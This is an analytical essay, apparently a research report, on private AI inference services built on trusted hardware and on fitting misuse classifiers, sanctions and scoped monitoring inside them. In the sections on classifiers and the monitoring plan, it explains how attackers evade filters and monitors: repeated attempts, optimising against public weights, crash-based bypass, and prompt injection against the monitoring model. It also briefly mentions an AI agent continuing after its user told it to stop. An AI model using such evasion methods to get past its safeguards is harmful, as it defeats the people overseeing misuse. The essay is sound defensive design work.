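Better hardware is some way off. Researchers are working on chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that no manufacturer has to store a copy. Open designs such as OpenTitan, which some Chromebooks use, let outsiders inspect the security chip's plans, but not the factory that makes it. Intel said in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that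 Intel also plans to improve attestation, but has given no date, and that it will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Servers open to these physical attacks will therefore be in use for years.

### Which defences help, and for which systems

| Attack | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading memory with an interposer | Guarded sites and random node selection | Prompts that reach the affected server |
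| Adding fake servers with stolen keys | A hardware inventory, and a second root of trust in the same machine | A copy of a listed server whose keys the attacker has stolen |
| Attacking from the host's software | Chip updates and attested host software | Flaws that nobody has reported or fixed |
| Watching memory accesses | Attested host software, and a tokenizer with uniform accesses | Leaks from other parts of the inference software |
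| Measuring encrypted replies | Padding and grouping tokens | Some information about length and timing |
| Misusing a chip maker's root keys | Keys from several companies | Companies under the same government |

Physical site security is probably the best defence against interposers. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. A stranger would struggle to get in, and an employee would risk being seen. But the equipment costs $159 and takes minutes to install, so an attacker needs only one person with a good reason to be near the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues also suggest that someone could add an interposer before the server reaches the data centre.

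None of the four interposer attacks applies directly to PCC on Apple's own chips. These chips have their main memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer, and Apple inspects and seals each server. That should make an attack harder, but no public test has shown how much harder. Apple's research environment doesn't give outsiders a real node to test.

**PCC on Google Cloud.** TEE.fail, DDRop and TDXRay all concern Intel's TDX, which PCC's servers on Google Cloud use. Apple's hardware ledger and second root of trust should keep out fake servers, but TEE.fail used a borrowed Nvidia attestation, which shows that Intel's and Nvidia's evidence must come from the same machine.

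Neither measure would stop someone from reading memory on a listed, genuine server. However, an attacker with a DDRop board would also have to control the host to do this, and Apple's attestation covers the host software. Attesting the host software is probably the most useful protection Apple has added for these servers, but nobody outside the companies has published an attack test of the whole system.

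The AMD attacks matter most for WhatsApp's Private Processing, because Meta controls the host and is also the company that users want to keep out. The phone can refuse chips that lack the latest fixes, but this protects only against flaws that AMD knows about.

In Google's Private AI Compute, the servers that receive requests use AMD processors, so the same kinds of attack are relevant, although Google uses its own systems to decide which servers to trust. No one appears to have published a physical test of Google's TPUs, which run the model, or of Nvidia's GPUs in confidential mode. TEE.fail made a fake machine look as if it had one of these Nvidia GPUs, but the researchers didn't read prompts out of a GPU's memory.

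## Running misuse classifiers inside the attested boundary

The better these protections work, the less a provider can see of people who use its models to write scams or plan attacks. Providers usually look for such misuse with misuse classifiers, which are models or rules that check whether a prompt or answer breaks a usage policy. Anthropic runs several during a conversation, each a version of Claude that checks for one type of violation, and combines them with human review.

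In an ordinary service, a classifier can read whatever the company stores and send its findings to staff. In a system like PCC, it would have to run inside the attested boundary, on machines that delete each prompt and can't identify the sender.

### What each kind of check needs

| What the check needs | Example | Can a stateless private server do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current prompt and answer | Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent | Yes |
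| A history of requests | Noticing that someone has tried 200 versions of a refused question | No, because it keeps no history |
| A human reader | Deciding whether a flagged image shows child abuse | No, because nobody can open the prompt |
| An identity | Banning a customer, or applying stricter rules to children | Only if the device can prove the relevant fact without revealing who the user is |

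OpenAI's safety systems for zero-retention customers have so far judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, such as when people repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate between accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, or when an AI agent carries on after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

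A classifier on a stateless server can still read the whole conversation if the phone resends it with each message. But an attacker who writes their own software can leave out or rewrite the earlier messages, and anyone can spread a dangerous project over several new conversations.

Human review is harder to fit inside the attested boundary. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for its staff to examine, even for zero-retention customers. People also need a way to challenge mistaken refusals. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, gave a talk on running safeguards in confidential computing, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

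Banning a user requires some form of identity. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, explains that after a high-confidence violation the company blocks the "safety identifier" of one user of an app. PCC's servers receive no such name or account, but some facts about a person can be checked without one. Gloria Z suggests that a third party could verify a user's age and that the device could then give the server a zero-knowledge proof that the user is old enough, which reveals nothing else.

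### A filter that reports nothing

The simplest private filter uses only the current request and keeps its verdict inside the boundary:

1. The node decrypts the prompt.
2. An input classifier gives it a score. If the score is too high, the node sends a standard refusal and stops.
3. Otherwise, the model writes an answer.
4. An output classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, because an answer about "flour" may look harmless until one sees that the user asked the model to call an explosive "flour".
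5. The node sends either the answer or the same standard refusal.
6. It deletes the prompt, the answer and both scores, and logs nothing about the verdict.

Gloria Z proposes a similar design, in which the attested software sends every prompt through safety classifiers. Anyone who checks the attestation and reviews the software can confirm that the service has a filter without seeing any prompts. Flagged data goes to a second private system, which makes the decision under its own privacy rules. A small classifier could therefore screen everything and leave the doubtful cases to a larger model. This still fits a stateless service if the second system is also attested and deletes the data.

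Including the classifier in the measured software doesn't guarantee that it runs. Reviewers have to confirm that every prompt passes through it before reaching the model, and every answer before reaching the user. They also need to check whether the node still answers when the classifier crashes. If it does, an attacker can bypass the classifier by sending text that crashes it.

The design's main weakness is that a refusal has no consequences. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts in a day, which is roughly what one of Apple's long-lived tokens allows, will succeed at least once with a probability of

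$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent. The same prompt will usually fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula suggests. A provider that can see a user's earlier attempts could stop an attacker after the first 20 refusals, but a stateless server has no record of those refusals to act on.

### The filter and Apple's five requirements

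PCC may use a prompt only to answer it. Running misuse classifiers to decide whether to answer seems to fall within Apple's stateless requirement, as long as the node deletes the classifiers' scores and caches with everything else. Keeping a count of a user's refused prompts until the next day would violate the requirement, even if the count included no prompt text.

Apple requires enforceable guarantees, so the node can't send prompts to an outside moderation service. The classifiers have to run on attested machines, and the code around them becomes part of the trusted computing base.

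The ban on privileged access makes a filter harder to maintain. When people discover a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past the safeguards, the provider will want to block it within hours. Engineers can't log in to a PCC node and add a rule, so they have to put out a new release. They also can't read refused prompts to find out which refusals were mistakes.

Meta has partly solved this last problem in a different product, a WhatsApp feature that detects scams on the user's phone. According to Meta (2026), messages never leave the phone, which records only the few signals needed to tell whether the feature works. A TEE then combines these signals into anonymous, differentially private totals. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a total that one person's data makes almost no difference to it. A chatbot's filter could produce similar totals, such as the share of prompts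 refused each day. These totals would still be a form of reporting, and they couldn't show whether any particular refusal was right.

#### Rules that change after the measurement

A classifier typically produces a score, and the node refuses a request if the score is above a separately set threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If the threshold is in a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, an engineer could change it to 1 and turn the filter off, or to 0 and make the node refuse nearly everything, and the attestation would look the same. A list of forbidden topics in an unmeasured file would be worse, since the operator could add a political party to it unnoticed.

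Tinfoil, a small private inference company, includes a commitment to its configuration file in the command that starts the operating system, and the hardware measures that command. According to Gloria Z, a startup program then enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the attached GPUs and adds the results to the signed report.

Meta uses separate entries in Cloudflare's log for components that change at different speeds. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of Meta's white paper, these include the base software, the language model and a list of trending topics. Meta updates the base software weekly and the models as needed. A provider could also give a list of filtering rules its own entry, so that it could respond quickly to a new jailbreak and still leave a public record of the change. But log entries for models stay valid for months, so an outdated classifier could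 remain acceptable for a long time unless Meta revokes it. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours.

#### Rules that differ by user

Non-targetability is easiest to preserve if the classifier applies the same rules to everyone. A provider may have good reasons to vary them, for example by age or country, or for a hospital whose staff ask about overdoses, but each variation reveals something about the sender to the server. If a service has a million users and four settings with ten options each, there are 10,000 combinations with an average of 100 users in each, and some users will be alone in theirs. A single yes-or-no setting for children would weaken non-targetability much less.

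#### Refusals that an observer can recognise

The size and timing of the reply may also reveal the verdict. Suppose an ordinary answer arrives as 300 small packets over six seconds, while a refusal by the input classifier arrives as one packet after 0.3 seconds. The outside relay's operator could then make a list of internet addresses that often seem to get refusals, which the design was supposed to prevent anyone from having.

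Checking the output creates a similar problem. If the node streams the answer as the model generates it, the classifier may have to cut it off partway, but waiting for the verdict may cause a visible pause. OpenAI's ordinary API sometimes delays a reply while it runs extra checks on a user who may be breaking the rules, and it sends no text if the check fails.

A node could disguise refusals by delaying and padding them, but the delay and length would have to vary as they do for real answers, because a fixed amount of padding would itself be recognisable. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says the company pads streamed replies so that network data doesn't depend on the size of each piece of text. That should help, although a short refusal might still produce fewer pieces than a long answer. Many harmless answers are short too, so an observer would probably get only a rough indication from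 one reply and a much better one from 50.

### Public software, secret classifiers

Verifiable transparency is the hardest of the five requirements to reconcile with a misuse filter. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect the software that handles prompts, but a provider usually wants to hide its classifiers from the people they are meant to stop.

A crude classifier might give points for certain words and refuse any prompt that scores 10 or more. If a prompt contains words worth 4, 5 and 3 points, it scores 12 and is refused. An attacker who has the word list can replace the third word with a synonym worth no points, which lowers the score to 9. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but someone who has the weights can still calculate how each change to a prompt would affect the score. They can test millions of versions on their own computer and send only the one that works.

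If the classifier's weights are secret, attackers have to test their prompts on the live service, which is slower, and an ordinary provider may notice. The provider of a private, stateless service won't notice, so secrecy is less useful there. Usage limits still help. At 1,000 requests per token per day, a million tests would take almost three years with one token, though a determined attacker would have several.

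When the classifier's weights are secret, honest users can't find out what the service refuses to discuss. A government could pressure a company to block questions about a protest, and the attestation would remain valid. No prompt would leak, but users would reasonably want to know about the censorship.

Some providers could manage with public classifiers. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers with published weights, compares them with the company's internal one. Each model had to apply several policies to a text and counted as correct only if it got every policy right:

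| Classifier | Weights | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | Secret | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Public | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Public | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking, a general model | Secret | 43.2% |

A gap of six percentage points is fairly small, and the public classifiers did slightly better than what was then one of OpenAI's strongest general models. But the test measured accuracy on existing texts, not how well the classifiers would resist attackers who had studied their weights. The risk of such attacks is the main argument for keeping the weights secret.

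These classifiers take a written policy as input along with the text, and Tinfoil already offers the larger one inside an enclave to customers who supply their own policies. A provider could therefore publish the classifier and keep only the policy secret, or publish a general policy and hide a few technical details about weapons. For a service that summarises messages, publishing everything seems reasonable because its worst answers wouldn't be very dangerous. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

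### Checking a classifier without seeing it

A provider that keeps its classifier secret can still give outsiders some evidence about it.

#### Encrypted weights and a logged hash

The provider could encrypt a misuse classifier's weights and release the key only to a TEE that has passed attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes this method for a proprietary language model. The cloud operator then couldn't copy the classifier unless someone carried out a physical attack on the server's memory.

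The provider also puts a hash of the classifier's weights in the transparency log, so outsiders can confirm that every user gets a listed classifier and see when it changes.

Meta already does this with Private Processing. According to PPC Land, its programs are listed as "auditable" and its models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each request) as "private". Tinfoil uses models with public weights, so anyone can calculate the fingerprint from the published files. Its enclaves reject any block of weights that doesn't match.

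The hash has to cover everything that affects the classifier's behaviour. Gloria Z warns that a careless method can give two different models the same hash, for example if it doesn't specify the order of the values. Take two inputs, 3 and 5, and the weights 2 and 4:

$$3 \times 2 + 5 \times 4 = 26, \qquad 3 \times 4 + 5 \times 2 = 22.$$

Both versions contain the same two weights, but if the node refuses any request that scores above 25, it refuses only when running the first version. A hash of the weights in sorted order would be identical for both.

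#### One-bit outputs

A logged hash doesn't show what the classifier does, so the public software around it should limit what it can do. A small published program can pass the classifier a prompt and accept only one bit in return, 0 for "answer" and 1 for "refuse". A 300-character prompt contains 2,400 bits at eight bits per character, so a malicious classifier couldn't copy the text into its one-bit reply.

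Some file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when the file loads, which would let a secret weights file get around the one-bit limit. Meta's servers use the safetensors format to avoid this.

The time a classifier takes can also leak information about a prompt. Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a malicious one could generate more reasoning for prompts on a chosen subject. The surrounding program can prevent this leak by always returning the verdict after the same delay.

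Limiting a classifier's output to one bit works well against copying prompts, but it doesn't prevent unfair rules. For example, a classifier could refuse every prompt that mentions a certain protest. If refusals are recognisable from the network traffic, an observer would learn which internet addresses had asked about the protest.

#### Attested test results

Outsiders could learn more about a secret classifier's rules by testing it. The provider won't hand over the weights, though, and the auditor won't hand over the test questions, because the provider could train the classifier to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into:

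1. After checking the TEE's attestation, the provider sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the model and the test program can't interfere with the rest of the system. It produces one overall score.
3. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

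When a server later loads the model, it compares the model's hash with the one in this statement and stops if they differ. Users' software can then confirm that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On the toxicity test, the compressed model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. On general knowledge, it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9%, mainly because of the compression and a shorter context.

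The prototype was slow because these enclaves had no GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper gives its overhead relative to a GPU as 21.7 times, but according to its own table, that is the overhead of an unprotected CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support confidential computing. Even the prototype's cost might be acceptable, because an audit has to run only once for each version of a classifier.

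OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot that used an Nvidia H100 GPU. Staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an open model, used in place of one of Anthropic's own, on a biology dataset that the institute hosted.

Both projects tested language models rather than misuse classifiers, but the same steps should work for classifiers. An auditor could measure how many known jailbreaks a classifier stops, how many harmless medical questions it refuses, and whether it treats questions about rival political parties equally. The result covers only what is in the test. If a classifier refuses every prompt containing one activist's name, a test with 10,000 harmless prompts won't reveal this unless one of them includes the name.

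The result also depends on the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware so that users can choose whose attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off but puts the weights and questions at greater risk, since breaking into any one of the TEEs would expose them.

A logged hash, a one-bit limit and an attested audit would make a secret classifier fairly safe for users' privacy, but it could still contain a narrow, hidden rule. To exclude that possibility, somebody outside the company would probably have to read the policy and the training data, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

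### The price in computing and mistaken refusals

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7% and the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the next version needed about 1% extra computing and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

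At these rates, the first version would mistakenly refuse about 3,800 of every million harmless prompts, and the second about 500. A service that needed 100 GPUs without a filter would need about 124 with the first version and 101 with the second.

Much of the saving in compute comes from running a large classifier only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged as suspicious. The lighter check screens all traffic and can be a linear probe, a short calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while processing the prompt. Both would fit inside the attested boundary because they need only the current exchange. However, Anthropic measured them on its ordinary service, and a confidential server might add some overhead, mainly for large classifiers.

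A probe also makes inspection harder. Its few thousand numbers can't be interpreted without the main model's weights, so a provider that published its probe but kept its model secret would reveal very little.

A filter adds only 1% to the computing a private service needs, which is too little to be a reason for leaving it out. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate than in a service that reports people, because a user who is wrongly refused loses only an answer.

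### What the private services say about filtering

Meta's Incognito Chat is the most prominent test of a private chatbot with a filter. Meta announced it for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. It runs on Private Processing, the same system that summarises messages. In August, Meta's launch page still described it as rolling out over the coming months, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*.

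Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot will steer people towards helpful information if it can, then refuse, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely", according to Associated Press' *Meta launches WhatsApp ‘incognito’ mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026). Users can exchange only text with it, and they must confirm their age because Meta doesn't allow children under 13. Cathcart also said the guardrails would err on the side of refusing anything that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal, according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline.

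This is close to the filter that reports nothing. The system needs some memory of the conversation to stop interacting with someone after several bad requests, but closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context. Someone the chatbot has cut off can presumably start again a few seconds later. Because the system leaves out images, Meta also doesn't yet have to deal with flagged pictures that a human would need to examine.

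When the chatbot needs to look something up, it sends a search query out of the protected system, through Meta's ordinary servers, to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters, allows five per prompt and doesn't attach the user's identity. The filter has to check these queries as well as the final answer, because a harmful request could do damage through a search.

Meta's message summaries and Google's Private AI Compute also have output checks that run on protected servers. Meta's check is a language model called "Output Guard". NCC Group (2025) included the model and its instructions in a review of Private Processing.

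Apple has said less about misuse. None of its five requirements for PCC concerns it, and Apple says it doesn't currently use its long-lived tokens to penalise abuse. This may not have mattered much in 2024, because requests to summarise an email or proofread a letter can do little serious harm. It matters more now that PCC runs agents and more capable models on Google's servers.

In Tinfoil Chat, automated checks inside the enclave compare the model's responses with part of Tinfoil's usage policy, and a flag can leave the enclave. Tinfoil doesn't filter its API, so someone could use that to avoid the checks. But they could also download one of Tinfoil's main models, which have public weights, and run it without a filter. An unfiltered API would be a bigger problem for a provider of frontier models with secret weights.

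None of these companies appears to have published how often its private filter refuses harmless requests or lets harmful ones through.

Critics of Incognito Chat have focused on what happens when the filter fails. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that what people ask an AI should remain private, but that users were "placing a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead users astray". Families have brought wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, but if neither the user nor Meta can retrieve a conversation, nobody can establish whether it contributed to a suicide. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) makes the same point about bad medical or legal advice.

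Gloria Z argues that worry about misuse is not a reason to oppose private AI, because outsiders can check that the software includes a safeguard without reading anyone's chats. This is a good answer to the claim that private services can't have safeguards, but it doesn't answer Woodward's concern about individual cases where a safeguard existed and didn't work.

The user, rather than the company, could keep the evidence. WhatsApp can save a report on the phone with the messages sent to Private Processing and the attestations of the servers that handled them, but this is off by default. Schnabl and colleagues go further and have the TEE sign a statement linking each prompt to its answer and to the model's audit score. The user could later show this statement to a regulator. Either record would help someone who survived dangerous advice and had kept the record, but a family trying to understand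 a death would often find no record on the phone.

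## Letting alerts, sanctions or sealed records leave the boundary

A private filter that reports nothing can't stop repeat offenders, refer a doubtful case to a person, or detect a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

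Some serious cases are hard to classify. A picture of an undressed child may be evidence of abuse or a photo that a parent took for a doctor, and a classifier will sometimes confuse the two.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under its 30-day retention rule, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to their 5.2 versions in November. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic says it keeps prompts to catch misuse spread over many requests. A provider that wants to catch such misuse without keeping readable prompts has to let something else leave the attested boundary, such as an alert, a sanction or a sealed record.

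### When US law requires a report

*Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires US companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes them available to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors.

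The same section doesn't require providers to monitor their users, read their messages or search for abuse material. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* confirms that federal law contains no such duty. One likely reason is that if the government made companies search, courts might treat them as its agents and apply the constitutional limits on government searches. The section's latest amendment, in December 2025, changed only what NCMEC passes on to the police, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

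A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report abuse material faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. A provider that can't read prompts, and so never learns of any abuse material in them, doesn't break the reporting law.

A filter inside the boundary is a harder case. Suppose a classifier detects an abuse image, refuses the request and deletes everything. The statute doesn't address whether a company has "actual knowledge" of something that only its software detected, for a fraction of a second. The company probably doesn't, since no employee could have found out, but a court might disagree.

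An alert that leaves the boundary probably gives the company knowledge. If a node reports that an account uploaded apparent abuse material, the company would presumably have to tell NCMEC, even if it no longer had the image. The law permits a report without the image, because providers decide what to include and can include only what they hold. But an account name without an image gives the police little to investigate. The provider must also preserve the contents of each report for a year.

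### Four things a private server could release

| What leaves | What the provider learns | Which of Apple's requirements it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, such as refusals per day | How common each kind of misuse is | Stateless computation, slightly |
| A sanction on an anonymous token | That whoever holds the token has broken the rules, and when | Stateless computation |
| A yes-or-no alert about an account | That a known customer probably did a particular thing | Stateless computation and non-targetability |
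| The prompt and answer | Everything the user wrote | Stateless computation, non-targetability if a name is attached, and the ban on privileged access if staff can choose what to open |

A total can expose someone if the provider can choose whom it covers. Suppose a provider requests the number of a company's 100 employees who have asked about self-harm, and the answer is 7. It then requests the number for 99 of them, leaving out one person, and the answer is 6. The provider now knows that this person has asked about self-harm, although both totals covered a large group.

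Adding random noise to each total, as Meta does in its scam detector, prevents this. Noise of around 10 in either direction would hide the difference between 7 and 6 but hardly affect a count of 10,000 refusals. However, if the system draws new noise each time, someone can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to about a tenth. The published software therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as add noise.

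**Sanctions on tokens.** Phones using PCC already send nodes a long-lived anonymous token that Apple could use for penalties. Since nodes keep nothing, a separate service would have to count violations. A node would report each violation to that service as a strike against the token's identifier, without including the prompt. After a set number of strikes, Apple would stop issuing one-time tokens to the holder of that long-lived token.

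This could help a lot against people who keep trying. In the earlier example of a filter that stops 99.9% of harmful attempts, 1,000 tries gave about a 63% chance of success. If the service cuts the person off after 20, the chance falls to

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 2\%.$$

But Dittmar and colleagues obtained six long-lived tokens in a row from one device, which allow 120 attempts and raise the chance to about 11%. Apple would also have to reject tokens with invalid signatures, which its servers accepted in the same tests. A thief who copied someone's tokens could get the victim banned.

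The timing of a sanction on a token might reveal whose token it is, even though the sanction doesn't directly reveal a name. The phone has to identify itself to Apple to get a new long-lived token. If Apple cancelled a token at 3:00 and a phone asked for a new one at 3:01, Apple could guess whose token it had cancelled. A random delay would make this harder.

A permanent ban is harder, because Apple would have to recognise the banned person when they came back for another token. In principle, the phone could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it isn't on a list of banned devices without revealing which device it is. Without something like that, a lasting ban requires Apple to link the anonymous token to a person, which the blind signature prevents.

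Business customers already accept the release of alerts about their accounts. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. An alert can be sensitive even without the text of the prompt. An alert labelled "self-harm" points to a specific person if each employee has a separate identifier, though it may not if the only identifier is the employer's account.

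To report an account, the node must be able to identify the account that sent the prompt, so an attacker who took over a node could search its prompts for a particular journalist's account. If the load balancer could identify the account too, the system would lose non-targetability altogether.

Releasing the full text of a flagged prompt gives a human reviewer the best basis for judging context, but it also gives up the most privacy. Once a node has an approved way to export a prompt, the privacy of all the other prompts depends on the classifier flagging the right ones, and someone who could lower its threshold could export everything.

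OpenAI's developer documentation describes a narrower arrangement called Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, then keep and review content its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing. This is fair to honest businesses, but it also gives a dishonest customer the chance to stop using the service or behave well for a while.

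### Why most alerts would be wrong

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ true alerts},$$

$$9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false alerts}.$$

Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. Checking every alert would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. For half the alerts to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

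A filter that makes these mistakes leaves about 10,000 harmless requests unanswered. If the provider receives alerts about accounts instead, it has about 10,000 false alerts on file. If it also receives the content, its staff read about 10,000 harmless private conversations to find 95 harmful ones.

A record of earlier flags would help. Say the 10 million requests come from a million people who send ten each, and the provider acts only when someone has three flags. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance that an innocent person got at least three would be about

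$$120 \times 0.001^3 = 0.00000012,$$

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three requests out of ten. Across a million people, that is an average of about 0.1 wrongly flagged users. Somebody who sent three harmful requests would get three flags about 86% of the time.

Real mistakes aren't independent, though. A toxicologist whose question about poisons sets off one false alarm will probably set off many more. Waiting for several flags removes random errors, but the people still flagged are mostly those misusing the service and those whose ordinary work looks like misuse. The second group may include nurses, novelists and security researchers, who might reasonably feel the system treats them worse than others.

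### How much twenty yes-or-no answers reveal

Limiting each release to one bit, a yes or a no, seems very strict. But the answers add up if the provider can ask repeatedly. Number eight people from 0 to 7, and suppose the person who sent a certain prompt is number 5:

| Question | Answer | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number 4 or higher? | Yes | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Is it 6 or higher? | No | 4, 5 |
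| Is it 5? | Yes | 5 |

Each answer halves the group, so three are enough for eight people and 20 are enough for

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

people. Thirty would be enough for about a billion.

A provider's real questions probably wouldn't split users in half, but a "yes" about a rare trait reveals more than a "yes" that halves the group. Suppose one user in 100 writes about a certain illness, one in 100 works in a certain industry and one in 100 lives in a certain town. If these traits are unrelated, three "yes" answers narrow the group to about one user in a million.

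Repeated answers can reveal text too. If the provider could choose any question and ask 1,000 a day, it could reconstruct the 2,400 bits of a 300-character prompt in under three days. The software must therefore limit the total number of answers about each user and restrict which questions the provider can ask.

Many alerts carry more than one bit. An alert with eight possible categories and four severity levels has 32 possible values, or five bits, so four such alerts could in theory reveal as much as 20 yes-or-no answers.

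Written explanations are riskier still. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out that a model inside a TEE can leak sensitive inputs through its outputs. It proposes training the model not to repeat such inputs word for word, and adding a module that checks the output and rewrites anything that still seems sensitive. That may be useful when people need a written answer. For a misuse alert, a fixed list of codes is safer, and researchers can check it by reading a few lines of the program.

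### Monitoring under a plan that both sides sign

*Auditor in a box*, a post about using AI models as neutral auditors, gives the example of a classifier that flags whatever its written instructions describe. The same software could flag "bioweapon synthesis" or "political affiliation", and a customer who can't read the instructions wouldn't know which.

*Auditor in a box* and *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, propose a system in which the customer has to approve the description. It works as follows:

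1. The AI company and the customer write a plan that specifies what the company may look for, which model does the checking and what may come out. Both sign it.
2. A TEE creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. Only the same software on the same chip can recover the private key.
3. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy.
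4. When the company wants to look for misuse, it sends the TEE the signed plan, the encrypted conversations and its questions.
5. The TEE rejects any question that the plan doesn't allow. It decrypts the conversations, answers the remaining questions and releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as one bit per run.

The company needs new signatures from both sides to widen the search. Because the TEE can process weeks of conversations together, it can detect an attack spread over many requests, which a filter that retains nothing cannot do.

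In one demonstration, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and a fictional AI company is allowed to ask only what share of the conversations are about work. The TEE checks the question against the plan, classifies the messages and releases totals for groups of at least three.

#### No longer zero retention

*Auditor in a box* states that this is no longer zero retention, because the conversations still exist and could leak. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and spends five seconds on each. Its nodes hold only about 580 requests at any moment. If the service kept encrypted copies for 30 days, an attacker who stole those copies and the TEE's private key could read 300 million requests. The attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs make this a real concern.

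A court could also order the company to preserve the encrypted copies, as one did with ChatGPT's logs, and might try to make both sides sign a plan for searching them.

Another weakness of step 3 is that the AI company does the encrypting, so it has the readable text first and could keep a copy. The plan limits only what happens inside the TEE. *Auditor in a box* discusses a similar problem with audits and suggests having an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, inspect a company's systems and return regularly to check that the monitoring is still connected to the real service. For a private chatbot, a better solution would be to run the main model inside the attested boundary too, and have the node encrypt the conversation before anything leaves.

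Tying the private key to one version of the software also complicates updates. A security fix changes the measurement, so the new version couldn't read old conversations unless the old version passed on the key. The published software would have to include rules for passing it on safely, or the company would lose access to old conversations with each update.

#### Tricking the monitor, and appealing against it

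The monitoring model's weights are public so that both sides can inspect it, but this also lets attackers practise on their own copy until they find text that makes the model ignore a harmful conversation, a technique called prompt injection. One defence is to approve several models and have the TEE pick one at random. If the attack works on only one of four models, it has a one in four chance of succeeding. Each side can also add its own secret filter against such attacks. The filter's permitted output is kept tiny so that it can't export the conversation.

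If the monitor flags someone by mistake, the customer can appeal inside the TEE in two ways. They can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, and show that the flag disappears. Or they can propose a second question, for instance to show that an apparent reference to a public figure is a product's internal name. The TEE checks these appeals under signed rules too, and an append-only log records each outcome.

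*Auditor in a box* is too optimistic in arguing that this process can resolve almost any dispute because someone who did nothing wrong should have evidence to prove it. A security tester and a criminal may send the same request, and the tester's evidence may be a contract that never appeared in the conversation. An innocent person who was only curious may have no evidence.

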